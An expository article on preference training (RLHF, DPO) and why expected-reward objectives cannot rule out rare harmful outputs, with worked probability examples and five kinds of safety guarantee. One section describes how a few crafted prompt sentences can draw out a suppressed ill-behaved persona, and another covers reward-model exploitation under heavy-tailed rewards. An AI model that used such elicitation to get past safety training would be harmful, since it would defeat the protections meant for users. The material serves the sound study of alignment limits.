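# Expected-reward objectives and worst-case output guarantees in preference training

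## How preference training works, and five kinds of guarantee

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between outputs. People mark the better of two answers to the same request, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers use them to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

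Both forms improve an average. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a request, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The average can look excellent while a few harmful answers keep a small probability, and a service that generates millions of answers may produce some of them. Whether preference training can rule such answers out depends a good deal on what "rule out" means, and researchers have used it in at least five different senses.

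### A probability for every output

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary to come next. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $m$ tokens is the product of these steps, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

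$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. If every token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, the answer has probability 0.9 to the power 100, or about 1 in 38,000. So a long answer can be typical of a model even though its exact wording is rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of length 20.

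Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with a toy customer-support agent that has four possible next tokens. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 the probabilities come out as follows.

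| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A sampling decoder draws a pseudo-random number and picks a token according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the agent denies the request about one time in fifty for the same prompt. Each chosen token joins the context and changes the probabilities of later tokens, so one unlikely early draw can lead to a quite different answer.

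A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, which is what "temperature 0" normally means. Its answers to the same prompt often still vary, even though it does not choose tokens at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a September 2025 test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers varied because server load affects how many requests are processed together, which changes the order of the server's additions, hence the rounding, and occasionally the top-ranked token. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

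The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, because an exponential is never zero. Every finite output therefore has a nonzero probability too. Only a change to the decoder can remove tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods select tokens by rank, not harmfulness, so a harmful continuation made of fairly likely tokens can still be generated.

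### RLHF, step by step

RLHF usually starts from a model fine-tuned on good example answers. This model also serves as the reference model for measuring change during the rest of the procedure.

**Comparisons.** The model produces two answers to a prompt and a labeller picks one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt concerns an email to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer is a polite draft apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one includes "Just say you were busy". Picking an answer is easier than writing an ideal one, which is much of the method's appeal.

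**The Bradley-Terry model.** To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one gives each answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal rewards give a coin toss; a gap of 2 gives the better answer an 88% chance. The formula follows if each labeller perceives the true reward plus random noise of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution) and picks whichever total is larger. Only the gap enters. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons therefore cannot identify the absolute level of the reward, and an answer that beats its rival may still be a bad answer.

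The **reward model**, a second network that is usually a copy of the language model modified to output a single number, learns $r$ from the comparisons. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

**The objective.** The last step adjusts the language model $\pi$ to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

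$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over prompts from the training set $D$ and over the outputs that the model samples for them. The second is the KL penalty, with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

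If training makes some output ten times as probable as before, its log-ratio is 2.3, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward each time that output is drawn. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training text, and a model that moves far from such text can produce outputs that score well but read badly. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then repeatedly samples outputs, scores them and slightly adjusts the probabilities. The reward and the penalty are both averaged over the model's own samples, so an output sampled once in a million draws contributes about a millionth of its score.

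### DPO, another route to the same objective

DPO skips the reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which one can rearrange to give the reward in terms of the best model: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

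$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the model is flexible enough, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but with finite data they can produce different models. DPO's loss is also an average, taken over the comparisons in a fixed dataset, and it acts directly only on outputs in that dataset.

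### Five guarantees

Neither objective described so far distinguishes a harmful answer from a merely clumsy one. Many safety methods therefore add a cost model, a learned score of how harmful an output is, separate from the reward for helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one on separate harmlessness labels and sets its zero at the border between safe and unsafe outputs, so that a positive cost means harm. In the example below, which uses that convention, a model receives two prompts equally often. Prompt A is innocent, and prompt B asks for instructions to hurt someone.

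| Prompt | Output | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A harmless answer | 100% | −1 |
| B | A refusal | 98% | −1 |
| B | One of 40 harmful texts | 0.05% each, 2% in all | +5 |

**1. A limit on average cost.** The requirement is $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$, where $C$ is the cost of a random output to a random prompt. Prompt A averages −1 and prompt B −0.88, so the model averages −0.94 and passes. It would still pass if it answered prompt B with a harmful text one time in three. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Its example has two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, which average −2.5. The paper also demonstrates the effect in a real model, whose average cost was below the limit while nearly half of its prompt-answer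 pairs were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, since it already met the limit.

**2. A limit on the average of the worst cases.** Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes. For a cost, where large is bad, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

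The best $\eta$ is the value at risk, the threshold at which the worst $\alpha$ fraction begins. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR for rewards, where the bad tail is the lower one; flipping the sign gives the version above. In the framework of *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the mean weights the whole cost distribution equally, while CVaR puts all the weight on the highest-cost $\alpha$ fraction. CVaR is never below the mean, so a given limit on CVaR is at least as strict as the same limit on the mean.

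A CVaR limit means little unless its $\alpha$ is known. In the example, 1% of all draws are harmful, so the worst 10% consist of that 1% at +5 and another 9% at −1, for an average of −0.4. The model therefore meets a limit of zero at $\alpha = 10\%$, but it fails at any $\alpha$ below 6%, and at 1% the CVaR is +5.

The stage at which prompts are averaged also matters. Risk-averse fine-tuning, as Liu, Wu and colleagues describe it, computes the CVaR of each prompt's outputs and then averages across prompts. Here prompt A has a CVaR of −1 and prompt B has +0.2, so the average is again −0.4. Good outputs now offset bad ones less within a prompt, but one prompt can still offset another. Only a separate limit for each prompt would prevent this. Such a limit comes close to the next guarantee, because if a prompt's CVaR at $\alpha = 1\%$ is at most zero, fewer than 1% of its outputs can be harmful.

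**3. A limit on harm probability for every prompt.** Harm probability is the chance that a sampled output to one fixed prompt is harmful. Write $F$ for the set of harmful outputs, as some judge (a classifier, another model or a person) labels them. The requirement is

$$P_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}(y \in F) \le \delta \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in a stated set.}$$

With $\delta = 1\%$ the example model fails, because prompt B has a harm probability of 2% and the innocent prompt can no longer offset it. The same model meets the limit on average cost by a wide margin, and even its harm rate averaged over the two prompts is exactly 1%. From here on, "worst-case output guarantee" means a proven limit of this third kind. What it covers depends on the stated set of prompts. A limit that holds for a thousand test prompts doesn't cover a new prompt that an attacker invents later, but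 a limit for all possible strings does.

**4. A limit on each particular harmful output.** *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) defines a certificate that a model produces a given text $y$ with probability at most $\epsilon_y$, whatever the prompt. This is more detailed than the third guarantee, but it is stronger only if the limits for individual texts add up to a small enough total. Suppose the limit is 0.1% per text. The example model passes because each of its 40 harmful texts has probability 0.05%, but 2% of its answers to prompt B are harmful. Guaranteeing a total of at most 1% would require a limit of 0.025% per text, which the model fails to meet.

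Real sets of harmful texts are too large to list, so Emde and colleagues call the summed limit intractable and instead report the largest single-text limit over a finite sample. They suggest that an operator who gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year should aim for a limit of about $10^{-9}$. That calculation covers only one forbidden text. If a thousand forbidden texts each had a probability equal to the limit, the operator could see nearly one a day. A tiny limit for each text can also sound more reassuring than it is, because any particular long text is improbable anyway.

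**5. Zero probability.** Every harmful output has a probability of zero. The example model fails, and so does any model that samples from a plain softmax, whatever its training. A system can meet this requirement only if a component outside the softmax removes harmful outputs, and only as reliably as that component detects them. Dai and colleagues started with this guarantee, requiring a cost of at most zero for every response that the model can sample to every training prompt. They judged that hard to ensure with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead, which is the first guarantee.

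### Three meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to prompts, sampled outputs or people. The worst case over prompts is the request on which the model does worst, which an attacker may have searched for. The worst case over sampled outputs is the worst response the model might give to a fixed prompt. A model can be robust in one of these two senses and weak in the other. It might refuse every ordinary harmful request in 999 of 1,000 samples but fail in the remaining one, or behave identically in every sample but fail on one odd phrasing. CVaR over a prompt's outputs addresses variation between samples, and the third guarantee covers both prompts and samples.

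The worst case over groups of users is a different problem, which concerns whose preferences count. The Bradley-Terry model in its usual form assumes that all labellers share one hidden reward, and Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) note in *EXACT* that conventional RLHF pools feedback from diverse users and overlooks how much they differ. A model could then please the majority and serve some minority badly on every draw. Liu, Shi and Sun treat this as a question of what to estimate: an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust aggregate. Rare harmful outputs raise the first two questions, about prompts and draws, which remain even if everyone agrees on which outputs are harmful.

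## The case that average-reward training leaves harmful outputs reachable

Critics of average-reward training hold that the objective leaves rare harmful outputs possible even when developers implement it well. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) raised this concern in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wrote that RLHF seemed to improve a system's average performance, but that its effect on worst-case behaviour was unclear. They noted that nobody had designed it to withstand attack and called for theoretical work on the question. Much of that theory is short because the RLHF objective has an exact solution.

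### The exact solution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective for that prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which lets one merge the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The terms in the lower half of that fraction do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

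$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term of $J$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal model. The full objective averages $J$ over prompts, and a model flexible enough to treat each prompt separately does best by matching $\pi^*$ on all of them.

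An exponential is never zero and $Z$ is finite, so $\pi^*(y)$ is above zero wherever $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is. A low reward shrinks an output's probability, but no finite reward can reduce it to zero. Training therefore doesn't change the support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. The reference model is a softmax, so its support contains every finite text, including harmful ones.

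The KL penalty keeps harmful outputs reachable. The derivative of the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y) - \beta\big(\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + 1\big)$, which grows without limit as $\pi(y)$ approaches zero. So however bad an output is, if its probability is low enough, raising it slightly lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward.

Replacing the KL penalty with another does not necessarily help. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) studied penalties of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, of which KL is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. Under mild smoothness conditions, they proved that the DPO derivation works exactly when the slope of $f$ goes to minus infinity at zero, and that this is equivalent to every optimum giving every output a positive probability.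 So no DPO variant in this family has an optimum that rules out any output. A penalty such as $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, whose slope at zero is −2, permits optima that give some outputs zero probability, but the DPO derivation fails for it.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some recent reinforcement learning methods omit the KL term. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. A softmax model can approach this optimum but never reach it, so lower-scoring outputs keep some probability.

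### The odds of harm after training

How small the probability gets matters more than whether it is zero. Let $F$ again be the set of harmful outputs. Adding up $\pi^*$ over $F$, adding it up over the safe outputs and dividing one total by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{P^*(F)}{1 - P^*(F)} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(F)}{1 - P_{\text{ref}}(F)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y \in F\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y \notin F\big]}.$$

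The odds of harm after training equal the odds before training times a ratio of two averages. The numerator is the average over the reference model's harmful outputs, and the denominator is the average over its safe outputs.

Suppose the reference model answers some prompt harmfully 1% of the time, the reward model scores every safe answer 5 points above every harmful one, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ratio is then $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, and the probability of harm falls from 1% to about 4.6 in ten million. The average objective therefore makes harmful answers much rarer, and a smaller $\beta$ would make them far rarer still.

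Suppose the reward model still scores 99.9% of harmful outputs (by reference probability) 5 points below safe ones, but mistakenly scores the remaining 0.1% as highly as safe ones. The exponential weighting doesn't make that 0.1% any less likely relative to safe outputs, so those outputs soon account for nearly all the remaining harm.

| β | Harm probability, perfect scoring | Harm probability, 0.1% of harmful outputs scored as safe |
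|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 14,700 | 1 in 12,800 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 95,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 48 billion | 1 in 99,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5 × 10²³ | 1 in 99,000 |

With the mistake, the harm probability stays near 1 in 100,000 however small $\beta$ is. If the reward model instead scores the same 0.1% of harmful answers one point above the safe answers, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, and the harm probability rises from 1% before training to about 18%. Stronger optimisation therefore makes harmful answers less likely only if the reward model scores them below the safe ones.

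Such mistakes arise because a single reward mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, as Chittepu and colleagues point out. A clear, detailed answer to a dangerous request may therefore gain as much reward for helpfulness as it loses for being unsafe.

The example favours the critics by giving every safe answer the same reward. Real safe answers differ in reward, and as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum concentrates on the best of them. A harmful output then keeps the floor shown in the table only if it is mistakenly scored as high as those top answers. If its score only matches an average safe answer, its probability shrinks toward zero.

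The fact that the optimal policy never gives harmful outputs exactly zero probability is much weaker evidence. The objective allows these outputs, but in the perfectly scored case with $\beta = 0.5$, removing all of them from $\pi^*$ would lower it by only about 0.0000002. A model that produces them once in 100,000 draws and a model that never does differ by 0.00005 in expected reward, which is too small to detect above the noise in any real training run.

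### Sampled training rarely meets the outputs in question

The exact solution describes the result of a completed optimisation. An algorithm such as PPO approaches that result by sampling, and it gets no direct training signal from outputs it never samples. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of producing no harmful ones.

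Training would reduce harm more and more slowly even if it used the exact gradient. A toy model shows this with one adjustable number, the log-odds of harm on one prompt, and a reward gap of 5 between harmless and harmful outputs. The gradient of expected reward with respect to that number is $-5p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of harm, so when $p$ is small, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to it. Over many small steps, $1/p$ then grows at a nearly constant rate. Reducing $p$ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million therefore takes about 100 times as many steps as reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

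Researchers have found related problems when the rare outputs are good ones. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which drawing a few answers from the base model and keeping the best finds an optimal answer almost at once. REINFORCE, a basic method that learns from the model's own samples, needs exponentially many steps in the same case because training first collapses the model's coverage of possible answers. Casper and colleagues also warned that errors in the reward model become difficult to correct with feedback once the language model stops producing varied alternatives. If the reward model overrates a harmful output that is never sampled, no one gets the chance to relabel it.

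*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under assumptions that include bounded gradients, that the first few tokens of a response supply nearly all of the learning signal in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The signal from later tokens stays small at every step, so the trained model remains close to the original model at those positions. It has mostly learned how to begin a refusal. If it samples an unlikely early token and doesn't begin one, it continues much as the untuned model would.

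The toy calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it gives each prompt its own parameter, while a real network shares its parameters across all prompts. Training the network to refuse thousands of common harmful requests also changes its responses to rare ones, and this generalisation is presumably why preference training works as well as it does. But the objective does not determine how far the generalisation extends, because the average reward does not distinguish a model that refuses to produce any harmful text from one that refuses almost all of it.

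### Comparisons say little about severity

The reward gap in the example was 5 points, and the final odds of harm depend on it exponentially. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 10 would reduce those odds by another factor of 22,000. But the two gaps are hard to distinguish from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers choose the safe answer with probability $\sigma(5) = 0.993$ at a gap of 5 and $\sigma(10) = 0.99995$ at a gap of 10. A hundred comparisons would be unanimous about half the time at a gap of 5, and nearly always at a gap of 10. A rude reply and a working recipe for a poison may each lose to a polite refusal every time, in which case the data don't show which was worse. The reward model then has to estimate the difference by extrapolating from other pairs.

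DPO has a similar ceiling. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived, each pair has a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the rewards that the current model implies for the winner and the loser. The weight is 0.007 when the winner's reward is higher by 5, and 0.00005 when it is higher by 10. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however harmful the loser is.

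Casper and colleagues concluded more broadly that comparisons lead to good median rather than good average performance. In their example, type A actions are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Type B actions are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise counts them as 0. Comparisons favour A, although B has the higher expected reward.

Pairwise comparisons can hide rare, severe harm. Suppose a cautious style of answer is always worth 1, while a bolder style is worth 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1,000 in the remaining case. The bolder style wins 99% of comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of 4.6 under the Bradley-Terry model, even though its average value is about −8. This happens only if the reward model cannot distinguish the disastrous case from the other 99. If it can, it will learn to give that case a low score, but not how low the score should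 be.

Separate harm labels, such as those used to train the cost model of Dai and colleagues, would supply some of the missing information. But the critics' argument is about what comparisons provide without such additions to preference training.

### DPO and the outputs that nobody ranked

DPO adds another difficulty because its loss involves only the two answers in each pair. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and a dataset of one comparison, in which a labeller preferred *a* to *b*.

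| Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Probability at one DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 45% | 50% |
| *b* | 0.5 | 45% | 0% |
| *c* (never ranked) | 0 | 10% | 50% |

The two ranked answers have equal reference probabilities, so these cancel and the loss is $\log\big(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum when $\pi(b) = 0$, whatever positive value $\pi(a)$ has. The worst answer's probability can therefore rise to one half, five times its original value, without increasing the loss.

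This also qualifies the earlier result that no output's probability reaches zero. When a labeller's choice is the only evidence about a pair, a larger reward gap always fits that choice better, so DPO keeps lowering the probability of the rejected response. That probability can become arbitrarily small, but the probability it loses must move to other responses.

The example seems to conflict with DPO's equivalence to RLHF, since the RLHF optimum keeps every output's probability near its reference value unless the output's reward shifts it. Pipano and colleagues explain how this protection is lost by proving that an altered RLHF problem, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, leads to exactly the same DPO loss as the ordinary problem. Minimising the loss is therefore equally consistent with a penalty that covers all outputs and with one that ignores nearly all of them.

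At the optimum of the altered problem, every ranked answer, including the winners, falls to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability if some unranked answer has a reward at least as high as the ranked ones. Such an answer is likely to exist when a prompt has two ranked answers and countless unranked ones.

Experiments confirm that preferred answers do lose probability, an effect known as likelihood displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports Razin and colleagues' finding that displacement is not necessarily a problem but becomes catastrophic when probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning, such as from a refusal to compliance. It also cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that DPO tends to push probability onto whichever token was already most likely at each position.

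*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed both effects in Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Preferred and rejected answers both lost probability, while the model's most confident outputs gained it. Training disproportionately suppressed outputs that were already improbable. If a harmful text starts out rare, this would normally make it rarer.

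DPO's loss allows probability to shift to unranked harmful outputs, but during typical training most of it seems to go to common outputs. This evidence supports the critics' claim that DPO lacks a safeguard, but not the claim that it generally makes rare harmful outputs more frequent.

### A penalty that is cheap to evade

The KL penalty might look like a safeguard against strange outputs, but like the reward it is an average, to which a rare output contributes little. Take an output with a reference probability of $10^{-12}$. Raising its probability to 0.0001 multiplies it by a hundred million, for a log-ratio of 18.4. The model produces it in only one draw out of 10,000, however, so the KL divergence rises by about $0.0001 \times 18.4$, or 0.002 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

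The formula for $\pi^*$ makes this move optimal if the reward model mistakenly scores the output at least $18.4\beta$ above the others, which is 9.2 points at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 1.8 at $\beta = 0.1$. A model has an immense number of outputs this improbable, and its reward model has trained on almost none of them.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a formal version of this observation for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows. If the reference model's outputs have heavy-tailed rewards, then for any target $M$ and any budget $\epsilon$, some model has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$.

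The proof raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ to the average reward, and then lets $t$ grow. Suppose that probability is initially $t^{-3}$, and the aim is to raise the average by 10 points.

- With $t$ = 1,000, one raises a probability of $10^{-9}$ to 1%, at a cost of about 0.15 nats.
- With $t$ = 1,000,000, one raises a probability of $10^{-18}$ to 1 in 100,000, at a cost of about 0.0003 nats.

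The same gain requires less KL divergence from the reference model as the chosen outputs get rarer, whereas with an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, it would require about 10 nats at every large $t$. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the average score can rise without limit while the true quality of the answers stays at the reference model's level. Such a model would behave normally on nearly every draw and, on the rest, produce outputs whose scores far exceed their true quality.

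Kwa and colleagues also proved results that count against this case. When the reward distribution has light tails, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality is light-tailed with no upper bound, then true quality rises without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. A bounded reward avoids the heavy-tail problem.

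They tested two open reward models to see which case applied. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so did the scores of a smaller Pythia-based model on random text. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could cover only a tiny part of all possible strings, and they think error and quality are not independent in practice. Still, they found no sign that the reward models of the time had the heavy tails that the theorem requires.

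The small calculation is more relevant than the theorem to the probability of harm, because it requires only an improbable output and a scoring error of a few points, not an infinite tail.

### From a rare draw to a chosen prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed, but an attacker can choose it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued that any undesired behaviour that still has a positive probability after training can be brought out by some prompt. They call their framework Behaviour Expectation Bounds.

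It gives each sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and measures a model by its average score. The model is a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one, $P_-$, with a small weight $w$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$, with weight $1 - w$. After a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the ill-behaved source a new weight:

$$w(s) = \frac{w\, P_-(s)}{w\, P_-(s) + (1-w)\, P_+(s)}.$$

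A prompt that the ill-behaved source would be much more likely to write raises this weight. The theorem assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ must on average add more than some fixed amount $d$ to the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. It also assumes that the average score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Then there is a prompt of

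$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The number of sentences an attacker needs depends on $w$ only through its logarithm. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/w)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20 for models of the Llama family. If $\log(1/w) = 20$, $d = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, five sentences are enough, even though $w$ is only about two in a billion. If preference training reduced $w$ by the factor of 22,000 from the worked example, $\log(1/w)$ would grow by 10, and the attacker would need two more sentences. Choosing the best of $n$ sampled answers adds only $(\log n)/d$ sentences.

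To test this on Llama 2 13B chat, the researchers fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, sampled sentences from it and gave them to the original model as a prompt. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, as their fitted values had predicted. The estimate of $d$ was about five times smaller for the pretrained model, which had not been through RLHF. The researchers conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour less likely but easier to single out with a prompt.

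The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the paper's summary suggests, where the result is said to cover any behaviour with a finite probability. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs an ill-behaved part that stays ill-behaved after every prompt and never becomes hard to distinguish from the rest. A stray harmful text with probability $10^{-12}$ is not such a part. Nobody can extract the true components of a model, so the experiment used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. The score applies only to the next sentence, not to a long answer. A strict limit on prompt length would also block the attack in principle, since a better-aligned model requires a longer prompt.

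Even so, the theorem shows a weakness in any argument that relies on ordinary prompts having a low probability of producing harm. If a coherent bad persona still has a tiny weight after training, the effort needed to recover it grows very slowly as that weight shrinks.

### Reachable at what rate?

The main objection to this position is that it applies to every softmax model, whatever its training, because they all have full support. If "reachable" means only "above zero", harmful outputs are reachable for the safest model as well as the least safe. Even a program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 can write any harmful text of 20 tokens, with a probability of about $10^{-94}$, and nobody would call it dangerous for that reason. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, states that what matters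 in deployment is how often a failure occurs under realistic use, rather than whether it can occur.

The objection succeeds against the claim that harmful outputs have nonzero probability, which follows from the softmax alone, with or without preference training. It does not refute the claims about how often such outputs occur. At a rate of one harmful output per million queries, a service with a million queries a day produces one a day on average, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates, while at a rate of $10^{-94}$ it would effectively never produce one.

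One way to define "reachable" precisely is as a probability. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all continuations, up to a set length, that a judge labels harmful. Because there are far too many continuations to check, they follow only the likelier tokens at each step and treat the rest as unknown. Although the four open models they compared all refused every one of 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, which produces a single answer per request, their harmful reachability differed by two orders of magnitude, with 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

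A failure rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure that looks negligible in training can become much more common when the prompts change, either because an attacker searches for prompts that cause it or because users ask for different things. Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes the attacker case.

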